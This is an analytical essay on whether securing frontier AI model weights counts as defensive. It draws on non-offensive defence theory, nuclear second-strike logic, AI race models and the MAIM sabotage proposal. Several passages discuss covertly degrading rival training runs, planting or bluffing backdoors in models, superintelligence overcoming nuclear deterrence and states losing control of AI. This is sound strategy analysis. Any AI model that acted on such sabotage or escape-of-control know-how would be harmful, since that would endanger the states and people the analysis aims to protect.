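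This is less alarming than it sounds because the two sides often run the same software, so if the holder reports a flaw and the maker fixes it, the rival's computers become safer too. Defences on land lack this effect, since a barrier in Bavaria protected nobody in Prague. The effect could be large. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But a holder can also keep flaws secret and save them for an attack, and a rival, who sees only the reported flaws, has no way to count the secret ones.

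A government needs years to rebuild an army for a new purpose, but a holder can change how it uses a model much faster. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can adjust how much the model refuses, and it makes the model more cautious with users who seem high-risk. It also offers approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses less. Governments can change access quickly too. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, in June 2026 when the White House imposed limits. Another order could presumably restore it.

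A state would still need targets, trained staff and a plan before it could run a hacking campaign. If Anthropic did send engineers to the NSA, that suggests fitting a model to an agency's work takes skilled people some time. But outsiders would see almost none of these preparations. A satellite can photograph tanks moving towards a border, but it can't show whether a data centre is being used to find ways into a foreign power grid or to help students with their homework.

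Guarding a model also discourages dispersal, which was Afheldt's way of leaving an enemy nothing worth hitting. Every extra copy of the weights is one more thing to steal, and a room that meets the highest security standard is expensive, so a careful holder will keep the weights at a few well-protected sites. Those sites become very valuable targets, and they may be cheap to attack if Gladstone AI was right about the cost of paralysing a data centre. Backups would let the holder start again elsewhere, provided it had enough spare chips. Even so, a rival in a crisis might decide to hit the data centres before the holder used them, which is the temptation Afheldt wanted to remove.

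### The arithmetic with a model added

Under Møller's two conditions for mutual defensive superiority, each side's defence must exceed the other's offence. Suppose A and B each have a defence of 80 and an offence of 50, so both are safe. Then suppose a frontier model adds 40 to its owner's defence and 40 to its owner's offence. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a model adds to a state's strength.

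| Who has a model, and what it adds | A's defence and offence | B's defence and offence | Is A safe? | Is B safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 and 50 | 80 and 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Only A: 40 to defence, 40 to offence | 120 and 90 | 80 and 50 | Yes | No |
| Both: 40 to defence, 40 to offence | 120 and 90 | 120 and 90 | Yes | Yes |
| Both: 5 to defence, 40 to offence | 85 and 90 | 85 and 90 | No | No |
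| A as before; B has a weaker model that adds 20 to each | 120 and 90 | 100 and 70 | Yes | Yes |

When only A has the model, B's defence of 80 no longer exceeds A's offence of 90, even though A has not bought or moved any tanks. B is still unsafe however well A guards the weights, because guarding them does not change what the model adds to A's offence.

Let *d* be what the model adds to its owner's defence and *o* what it adds to its owner's offence.

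- If only A has the model, B is safe when 80 > 50 + *o*, which means that *o* must be less than 30.
- If both have the model, each is safe when 80 + *d* > 50 + *o*, which means that *o* may exceed *d* by anything less than 30.

If both sides have the model, their safety depends on how much more it helps attack than defence. Each began with 30 points to spare, so they can tolerate some bias towards attack. With a bias of 35, as in the case where the model adds 40 to offence and only 5 to defence, both become unsafe. If only A has the model, *d* drops out of B's condition, because the model strengthens only A's defence. A can therefore say truthfully that its model is mainly useful for defence, and B may still be in danger.

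B can do without a model as good as A's if something else adds more than 10 to its defence, such as fixes for shared software that A's model finds and A makes public. A weaker model of its own might also be enough, and rivals already have some. Chinese developers publish *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone may download. AISI found that these models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on hacking tasks in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. The Decoder puts the newer gap at about four months on some tests and seven on The Last Ones. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's older models and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model may not have done as well. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the latest jumps at the frontier. Even a four-month lag could leave B exposed for a while, since the field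 went from The Last Ones to Zero Energy in about seven months.

So far, the evidence suggests that models help attack more than defence. In early November, experts could see the surge in fixes but no matching surge in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC does not think that AI has made ordinary good practice obsolete. The rise therefore shows a bias towards attack mainly against organisations that neglect the basics. For well-run networks, the best evidence is Zero Energy, where nobody was on watch. This evidence is too weak to quantify the bias or to show whether it exceeds the margin that any two real states have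 to spare.

### Can a state hold such a model and still be defensive?

The best reply to the objection comes from Møller, who judged whole postures and refused to classify individual weapons as offensive or defensive. By his standard, holding a dual-use model should no more make a state offensive than owning tanks made Switzerland offensive. For example, if A keeps its model but cuts the rest of its offence from 50 to 35, its total falls to 75, and B's defence of 80 is enough again. Someone who took the territorial standard literally could even argue that a state with a model but no army fit for invasion is not offensive at all, because a model cannot occupy a province.

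The reply is partly right. Suppose Switzerland had the world's best model under the highest grade of security, an army built to fight at home, and no agency that attacked foreign networks. Its neighbours would have much less to fear than if a state with a large invasion force and a hacking agency held the same model under the same security. The objection moves too quickly from the model's power to whether guarding it is defensive, and leaves out the holder's forces and plans.

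The literal version of the reply fails because, as Däniker saw, an attacker does not need to take land. Knocking out a state's power grid is an attack even if no soldiers follow.

Once damage over networks counts, cuts to other kinds of offence may not make up for it, a problem the single totals don't show. Suppose 20 of B's 80 points of defence protect its networks, and 10 of A's 50 points of offence are for attacking networks. If the model's 40 points all go to network attack, A has 50 points of network offence against B's 20 of network defence. Scrapping all of A's tanks would not make B's networks any safer. To reassure B, A would have to show restraint in network attack, for example by using the model only on its own networks.

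Such a rule would resemble Møller's limit on counter-attacks, with computer ownership in place of the border. American agencies could run Mythos against their own classified systems and use it to remove intruders. Testing it on Russian or Chinese networks, if they really do that, would break the rule. The rule would be much harder to check than Møller's. Under his limit, neighbouring states could look for bridging equipment and transport, but outsiders can't see which networks a model is working on. The rule would also forbid spying, which the major powers show no sign of giving up. A spy who can read a network often has much of the access a saboteur would need, so a rival that discovers an intruder may not know whether it is there for spying or sabotage.

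The argument that a country's overall posture is defensive is hardest to make for the United States, which has forces that can fight all over the world and an intelligence agency whose job includes cyberattacks. Conetta proposed separating reach from offensive strength, but a model has both even when it is kept at home. The nearest equivalent to his plan would be for the United States to lend the model to allies, who would use it to search their own networks under their own supervision. But the United States would still have the weights and could use the model to attack without asking them.

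## Second check: what does a rival lose when it can no longer steal the model?

A holder can attack a rival's networks equally well whether or not it guards the model, because guarding the weights doesn't make the model better at finding flaws. Someone who defends guarding can therefore argue that building the model created the threat and that guarding it didn't add to it.

That is true of the holder's capabilities, but a lock may greatly change the rival's. In the earlier example, guarding the model left A's totals unchanged, but it could determine whether B stayed at 80 points of defence or stole a copy and rose to 120. Without the lock, the rival might have stolen the model, the holder might have published it, or nobody might have built it. How much the rival loses depends on which of these would have happened.

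### Never built, easily stolen or openly published

Compared with a world where nobody builds the model, the rival is worse off because the holder has gained a powerful tool and become a more dangerous opponent. A policy of building and guarding the model is therefore not purely defensive. But this harm comes from building the model, so it gives the rival no particular reason to object to guarding it.

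The decisions to build and to guard a model are not entirely separate, though, because a developer may build one only if it expects to keep it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says that American laboratories spend billions on training and try to recover the money through subscriptions and paid access. That works only if competitors can't offer the same abilities. Guarding a model may therefore add to the threat indirectly, by making the next one worth funding. This effect has probably been small so far. OpenAI and Anthropic built their current models behind security that reviewers placed at or just below RAND's level 3, so weak security clearly didn't deter them. They may simply not have been harmed by it yet, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

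The objection is strongest when the rival could otherwise steal the model easily. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* lists what China could do with a stolen American model. China could look for unknown software flaws, write malware that is harder to detect, speed up its own AI research, and train smaller, cheaper models that need fewer of the chips it struggles to buy. It could also find and fix flaws in its own networks. A peaceful rival would have no reason to mind losing the malware, but it would have good reason to mind losing the repairs, because the holder can use its copy of the model to find the same flaws.

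Whether the rival has a fair complaint depends on what else the holder does. Nobody has a right to steal, and a rival that wants to be safe does not need the model file itself. If the holder reports the flaws it finds, or makes the rival safer in some other way, protecting the model takes away little that a peaceful state could claim. If the holder does none of this and keeps attacking foreign networks, the rival has the same grievance that B had when A strengthened its defence and kept all of its offence.

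A stolen copy would also be worth less than the original, because the thief has fewer chips to run it on. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74% and China's at 14%. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run roughly five times as many copies. Theft would reduce China's disadvantage but not remove it, so preventing theft would deny China something less than equality.

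If the alternative is publication, the rival gets a copy for free, and so does everybody else. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled who has most to gain. Each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute, such as a stolen copy or a similar foreign model. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance of still lacking a substitute after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*). The less likely a group is to find a substitute, the more publication does for it. With Commey's baseline waiting times, which are assumptions and not measurements, the position after one year is as follows:

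| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of still lacking one after a year |
|---|---|---|
| State agencies and other well-equipped adversaries | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers with no other route | Very long | Close to 100% |

Publication helps opportunists most and state agencies least. Withholding the model therefore keeps it from petty criminals, but also from hospitals and small firms that could have used it to protect themselves, including those in the rival's country. Commey finds that each of four release policies is best under some conditions, and does not conclude that developers should publish. A rival would prefer publication if it fears the model's holder most, but if it fears criminals more, guarding the model looks defensive even to the rival.

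Sharing can also be partial. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return.

### Criminals threaten both sides

An easily stolen model also endangers the rival, because someone else may steal it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, recall that criminal groups stole and used US government cyberweapons, endangering people in America and elsewhere. They add that thieves who steal a physical weapon's design may lack the materials to build it, whereas a cyberweapon's code is the weapon itself. Model weights fall somewhere in between because a thief still needs chips to run them, but a gang could do a lot of damage with one copy on rented machines.

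In autumn 2026, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. Better protection for weights would not have stopped it, because the attackers relied on cheap open models and resold access, not on stolen weights. But they took up whatever AI they could get, which suggests that criminals would also use a leaked frontier model. Most of their tools were not the best available, so the same people would be more dangerous with a frontier model, and they would have no reason to spare Chinese companies.

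A rival should therefore welcome some security measures more than others. A peaceful rival benefits from all the measures in RAND's first three security levels, but the measures added at levels 4 and 5 are aimed at states. A rival with good hackers would like the holder to be secure enough to stop a criminal gang but not quite enough to stop the rival. If the reported assessments are right, American developers are now close to that level of security.

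Even so, security against gangs and security against states are hard to separate. A third state could steal the model and then lose it to criminals, so China has some interest in an American laboratory that can keep North Korea out. Criminals may also get better at stealing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that AI may change how much expertise it takes to steal weights, and security that defeats a gang today could fail against the same gang using a better model. Over time, more of the security that now seems necessary only against states may turn out to be necessary against criminals too.

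### Why guarding could speed up a race

Securing a model may also affect how quickly both sides build the next one. Suppose two states are racing to build a very powerful AI, and either could easily steal it from the other. Winning would be worth less, because the winner would not stay ahead for long. Losing would be less frightening, because the loser could soon take a copy. Strong security makes winning more valuable and losing more frightening, so both states have more reason to hurry. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that theft, or the threat of it, lowers the expected benefit of racing by making a big advantage harder to achieve, and that better cybersecurity could remove this disincentive.

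The argument fits into a short formula. Let *W* be what winning is worth, *L* what losing costs, and *s* the probability that theft wipes out the winner's lead. The winner can expect to gain (1 − *s*)*W*, and the loser can expect to lose (1 − *s*)*L*. The stakes of the race are the difference between winning and losing:

stakes = (1 − *s*)(*W* + *L*)

With *W* and *L* both set at 100, better security raises the stakes several times over:

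| Probability that theft wipes out the lead | Expected gain from winning | Expected loss from losing | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 180 |

The table assumes that both sides improve their security together. Suppose instead that only A does, so that B's chance of stealing from A falls to 0.1 while A's chance of stealing from B stays at 0.8. A now expects to gain 90 by winning and to lose 20 by losing. B expects to gain 20 by winning and to lose 90 by losing. The stakes are 110 for each of them, up from 40. A's improved security alone has created a security dilemma, because B has changed nothing but now faces a much worse defeat and has more reason to race.

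Several formal models support the idea that higher stakes make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead gives a large chance of victory. A lead that nobody can steal is likely to be more decisive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) found that two states can agree to pause more easily when the winner's advantage is smaller. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, once the market for artificial general intelligence is large enough, firms race towards it even though the expected value of achieving it is negative.

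### Why a secure lead could slow it down

High stakes give a state a reason to cut corners on safety only if doing so improves its odds of winning. Suppose that cutting corners does 10 units of harm to the state and raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If the stakes are 40 units, the better odds are worth 4, so the state has no reason to cut corners. If the stakes are 180, the better odds are worth 18, so it does have a reason. But a leader that is far ahead and knows that nobody can steal its work might improve its odds by only 2 points. Even at stakes of 180, that improvement is worth just 3.6, so this leader has no reason to cut corners.

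Many people on the holder's side believe that guarding a model can make a race safer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that neck-and-neck competition would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. It calls for the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which, according to the paper, would also help safety talks with China.

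*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the benefit by modeling a follower six months behind the leader. The follower's own research adds a certain amount of progress each month, and *diffusion*, meaning everything it learns from the leader, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

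Gan then halved the rate of diffusion to represent better security for the leader's algorithms. The follower's catch-up time rose to 14.9 months. The probability of a catastrophe changed as follows:

| What the leader does | Diffusion as before | Diffusion halved |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses for 12 months | 29% | 25% |
| Pauses for as long as it can without losing the lead | 29% | 18% |

If both countries raced at full speed and diffusion stayed at its original rate, the probability would be 80%. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and do not estimate the real danger, but they show that most of the gain from slower diffusion comes only if the leader pauses for longer. The table covers only cases in which the leader pauses. Guarding weights alone would not halve diffusion, because a follower also learns from published research and from a model's answers.

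### Which effect is larger?

An older model contains both arguments in one fraction. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams that each have a certain capability and choose a level of precautions, *p*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. Its project succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise ends in disaster. *Enmity*, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to another team's successful project. It runs from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

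If everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own precautions to just below *p* − Δ, where *p* is the leader's level of precaution. That gives the runner-up an expected payoff of about *p* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it *p*(1 − *e*), which is at least as good as long as *p* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore set *p* as high as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it.

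The leader's precautions equal its lead divided by enmity, and guarding the model can raise both. It protects the lead, but it also makes losing worse, because the loser can't take a copy afterwards. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, precautions are 0.4. If guarding doubles the lead to 0.4 and raises enmity to 0.8, precautions rise to 0.5. If enmity rises to 0.8 but the lead grows only to 0.25, precautions fall to about 0.31. The leader becomes more careful only if guarding increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

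The effect of preventing theft therefore depends largely on when the rival would have stolen the model. Theft during the race shortens the lead, so preventing it gives the leader more time, whereas theft after the race makes losing less bad for the rival, so preventing it mostly raises the stakes. If the race has no clear finishing line, as Anthropic believes, every theft shortens the lead somewhat and also makes losing somewhat less bad.

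The laggard's behaviour matters as much as the leader's. Stafford and colleagues found that a lopsided race is safer than a close one if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is too far behind to have much hope of winning. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is capable, it will cut corners to get ahead, and the danger falls if it catches up. Roussel and colleagues likewise describe a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing. China has first-rate laboratories and is not far behind, so it looks more like the capable laggard than the hopeless one. Security against theft that keeps China a few months behind could put it in the position where taking risks is most tempting.

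Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for this behaviour in 338 people. Paired players repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which paid more but increased the player's own risk of a setback. Players tended to choose the unsafe move more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead, which fits both arguments. But this was an exploratory result, found after the planned hypotheses had failed, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. The opponent's last move predicted players' choices more reliably. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after seeing the other player do so. If states behave the same way, a reckless follower could make even a secure leader hurry.

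It also matters whether the leader would use its extra time for safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that slow down voluntarily when the risk of a shared disaster is high and race when it is low. In one pattern in the model, the leader gets a chosen distance ahead of what is known to be safe, then stops until safety research or its competitor catches up. The leader therefore has to believe in the danger, and some American developers say they do. According to the paper, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slowing development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

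A Chinese official would find it hard to rely on this. The same company's essay on 2028 says that whoever controls a new military ability could deploy it within weeks, and presents the lead as a way for democracies to negotiate on favourable terms. Strong security could also use up some of the time it gains. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that protection against states would greatly slow a company's safety and capabilities research.

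The argument that guarding a model speeds up a race assumes only that two states care about winning and can improve their odds by hurrying. The opposite argument, that guarding slows the race, assumes that the leader is well ahead, sees the danger and chooses to wait, and that the follower does not respond by taking bigger risks. Those conditions could hold, but a rival has little reason to count on them while the leader is still going as fast as it can.

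### What a determined rival can still get

A rival that cannot steal the weights can still copy some of the model's abilities through *distillation*, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Securing the weights may therefore deny the rival less than the argument so far assumes. Just Security describes disclosures from February 2026 in which Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place within hours.

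A cap on outgoing data would barely affect this. If each of those answers ran to 1,000 words, all 16 million would total about 100 gigabytes, a twentieth the size of a two-terabyte weights file. They would also be mixed in with the answers the holder wants to send to paying customers. The SL5 draft covers outputs as well as weights, but a company can protect its answers completely only if it stops selling them.

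Nobody outside the labs knows how much China gains from distillation. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close by distilling American models and exploiting gaps in chip export controls, but it has a commercial interest in tighter rules on both. Just Security, which also wants tougher action, concedes that the gain is hard to measure from outside and probably varies.

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China disagree, partly because they measure different things. Just Security puts China's average lag since 2023 at about seven months. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the former White House adviser David Sacks put the US lead at six to nine months in June 2026, while Stanford University's AI Index suggested that it had largely gone. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence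 estimate that Chinese models trailed by 6% in performance in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the shortfall at around 3%. The gap may now be widening. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

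No one has publicly confirmed that Chinese developers stole any weights to get this close. If they didn't, perfect protection for weights would leave the gap roughly where it is. Commey's model gives a way to estimate what the rival would lose. Each route to a substitute has its own yearly rate, and the rates add up. A total of 0.95 a year gives an average wait of 1 ÷ 0.95, or 1.05 years. If theft contributed 0.2 of that total, removing it would leave 0.75 and lengthen the wait to 1.33 years, a little over three months longer. If theft contributed 0.6, the wait would grow to almost three years. Nobody has measured theft's share, but the record so far fits a small contribution better than a large one.

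That could change if holders stop selling access to their best models. Anthropic at first released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and The Cipher Brief argues that unreleased models are the ones most worth stealing. A rival has to query a model to distil it, so the more tightly a holder restricts access to its best models, the more the rival loses when it can no longer steal them.

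## Third check: what does a rival lose when it can no longer sabotage or inspect the model?

A rival that cannot copy a model might still try to sabotage it, or at least find out what it can do. Good security makes both harder, but the rival may not be worse off as a result. During the Cold War, many strategists, and eventually both superpowers, came to think that protecting certain weapons made everybody safer, including the state the weapons were aimed at. If guarding a model works the same way, the objection that it further harms the rival fails.

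### Why protected missiles reassured the other side

Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that hydrogen bombs deter an attacker only if enough of them would survive the attack. Two states that had them would therefore not automatically deter each other, as many people assumed. American bombers were based at airfields that the Soviet Union could easily locate, so a Soviet leader might think he could destroy them on the ground, and an American leader who feared this had a reason to launch them first.

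Putting missiles in concrete silos or submarines weakens both temptations:

1. If A's missiles can survive a surprise attack, B gains little by launching one, because A would retaliate.
2. A does not have to launch at the first alarm, because its missiles will still be there if the alarm turns out to be real.
3. B therefore has less reason to fear that A will launch in a panic.
4. If B protects its own missiles too, A gets the same reassurance.

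A *second-strike force* consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. A guest on a podcast by the careers charity 80,000 Hours described the ability to strike second as the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. Jervis similarly concluded that any state that a surprise attack cannot destroy can wait to see what its neighbour does.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much difference survival makes. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and *I* the cost of mounting the strike. If waiting keeps the peace and costs nothing, striking first pays only when the prize is worth more than

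*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. If a first strike has a 90% chance of success, any prize above about 122 justifies it. If silos and submarines cut the chance to 10%, the prize has to exceed 9,100.

### Why missile defence for cities did not

Most American arms control experts came to see a missile shield over a city as more dangerous than a missile in a silo, even though the shield seems more innocent because it can only save lives. Suppose country B has 1,000 warheads and country A has a shield that can stop 100. If B attacks first, 900 get through and the shield hardly matters. But if A attacks first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, the shield can stop all the warheads B has left. The shield is therefore worth most to A if A starts the war, and B's obvious response is to build more missiles.

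Jervis's more general account of invulnerability applies here. A state that becomes safe by growing much stronger than its neighbours gains "a base from which it can exploit others". He preferred mostly passive safety, which protects a state without giving it a way to menace others. He thought mutual deterrence came close to this because neither side could protect itself.

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of this reasoning into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty banned missile defences covering either country's whole territory. It allowed each country two small sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. They also agreed not to interfere with each other's spy satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Each side could make its missiles as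 hard to destroy as it liked, provided the other could still count the launchers.

Many people rejected the idea that a government should leave its own citizens exposed. The Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin argued in 1967 that missile defences did not cause arms races. Donald Brennan, an American strategist who favoured missile defence, popularised the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to ridicule the policy. President Reagan asked in 1983, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" The critics had a serious point, because deterrence can fail through accident or madness, and a country without defences then has nothing to fall back on. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The two countries have avoided nuclear war both with the treaty and without it, so the argument remains unsettled.

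### Is a guarded model like a missile in a silo?

A data centre built to the SL5 standard is more like a missile silo than a missile shield, because it protects a powerful instrument rather than a population. But silos reassured the other side only because both sides had missiles, the missiles deterred attack by threatening retaliation, and neither side could disarm the other.

China has its own models, which are a few months behind the best American ones. With nuclear weapons, being behind did not matter much, because a second-rate warhead destroys a city about as well as a first-rate one. Being behind matters more with models, because they compete more directly. If the holder's model has already found and fixed every flaw that the rival's model can find, the rival cannot use its model to retaliate over networks.

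Models do not fit the condition about retaliation. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most silos, so they were useful mainly for punishing an attack. Owners of nuclear missiles hoped never to use them, but the holder of a model wants to use it all the time. The model can break into networks every day, quietly and cheaply, without waiting for the other side to act.

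The idea that a model could disarm a nuclear power is more speculative, and no public evidence suggests that any current model could. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, doubts that even an early superintelligence could do it, because a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks. More exotic methods, such as using tiny drones to jam missile launchers, would probably miss some launchers, and dozens of warheads might survive. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might overcome nuclear deterrence altogether.

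How quickly a new capability arrives matters here as much as how powerful it is. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that long-range missiles improved in small steps, which gave each side time to protect its forces. If the United States had acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviets still relied on bombers, it would have been tempted to strike before they caught up, and the Soviets would have been tempted to strike first to prevent that.

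For now, a nuclear-armed rival can tolerate a guarded model, though it could not tolerate an enemy able to disarm it. The nuclear comparison is less reassuring if the holder is using the guarded data centre to build something far more powerful. Because of that possibility, some researchers argue that the most advanced AI projects should stay open to attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state with sole control of *superintelligence*, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, could dominate all other states, and would endanger them if it lost control. They therefore expect any great power to sabotage a rival's attempt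 to build superintelligence. If every state knows this, they argue, none will dare to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

The threatened sabotage might begin with a state covertly degrading a rival's training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The trigger Hendrycks and his co-authors most often suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that this sabotage is preemptive, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

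*Superintelligence Strategy* accordingly recommends that developers protect model weights well enough to stop terrorists and rogue insiders, but not well enough to stop superpowers. It also recommends that states be able to watch one another's projects and reach understandings not to fortify them. Data centres should be far from cities, so that attacking one would kill fewer people. If a state starts to build a fortified site anyway, its rivals can sabotage the site during construction.

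MAIM deliberately leaves data centres exposed, as the ABM Treaty did with cities. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, objects that this reverses Cold War logic. In his view, peace lasted because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM needs both sides to be able to. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that comparisons with nuclear deterrence are mostly unhelpful, since MAIM never relied on retaliation. That is a fair defence of the mechanism, but it doesn't solve Wohlstetter's problem. The treaty let each side protect its weapons while leaving populations exposed, but MAIM exposes the very thing that others fear, much like the bombers on their airfields, so an owner who expects to lose it soon has a reason to use it first.

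### The same locks stop thieves and saboteurs

MAIM requires security strong enough to keep AI from non-state groups but weak enough for countries to see each other's progress and sabotage it, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states explicitly. Delaney concludes that anyone who favours MAIM should not pursue the top level of security.

In principle, a holder could block theft without blocking sabotage or inspection. If outgoing data were capped at one megabit per second, stealing the weights would take months, but a spy could send out a 10-kilobyte progress report in less than a tenth of a second. The cap also would not stop a malicious program from coming in.

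The other measures at the top level are less selective. The signature check on programs rejects both a criminal's backdoor and a foreign agency's sabotage tool, and an isolated network keeps both out. Careful vetting of staff is aimed at an insider who might sell the weights, but it would also catch one who was passing information to the Chinese government.

Computer security can't stop a missile or prevent someone from cutting power lines outside the site. A holder that perfects it therefore leaves its rivals with only the more violent options. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, this kind of deterrence would rest solely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja worry especially about states with weak AI programmes. They suggest that Russia might prefer outright war if it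 lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Many people on the holder's side want the model shielded from rivals. Gekker and colleagues describe a strategy in which the US government would commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a state stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure. Officials would keep the detailed plan largely classified and publish a vaguer version to deter adversaries.

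### Would sabotage keep the peace?

If MAIM could not work anyway, a rival would lose little when a model's holder blocked sabotage. Critics have challenged MAIM on several grounds, starting with whether a state could tell when to act.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies would count chips and data centres but could miss a better algorithm, which may matter just as much and is much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model built with far less money and hardware than American developers used, and senior officials in Washington said they were surprised. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, and attack.

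*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do. It also identifies a circular dependency in MAIM. Under the proposal, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach it cannot detect, and it may need the inspections to detect one.

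Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for others to notice. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. Nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody has defined which cyberattack on it would bring a nuclear response. The comparison is limited, because a power failure is visible to everyone and an intelligence recursion might not be.

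Another dispute is whether sabotage would achieve much. Abecassis notes that developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, which slowed both without halting either. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

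Defenders of MAIM have better answers here. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. Protecting both would take money and time away from research. Delaney adds that a state could claim to have planted a backdoor in a rival's model. Even if it was bluffing, the rival's generals might hesitate to trust the model with anything important.

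The threat of sabotage may not deter a state if sabotage would only delay its project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND observe that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that escalating attacks could at least push a determined state towards less dangerous methods.

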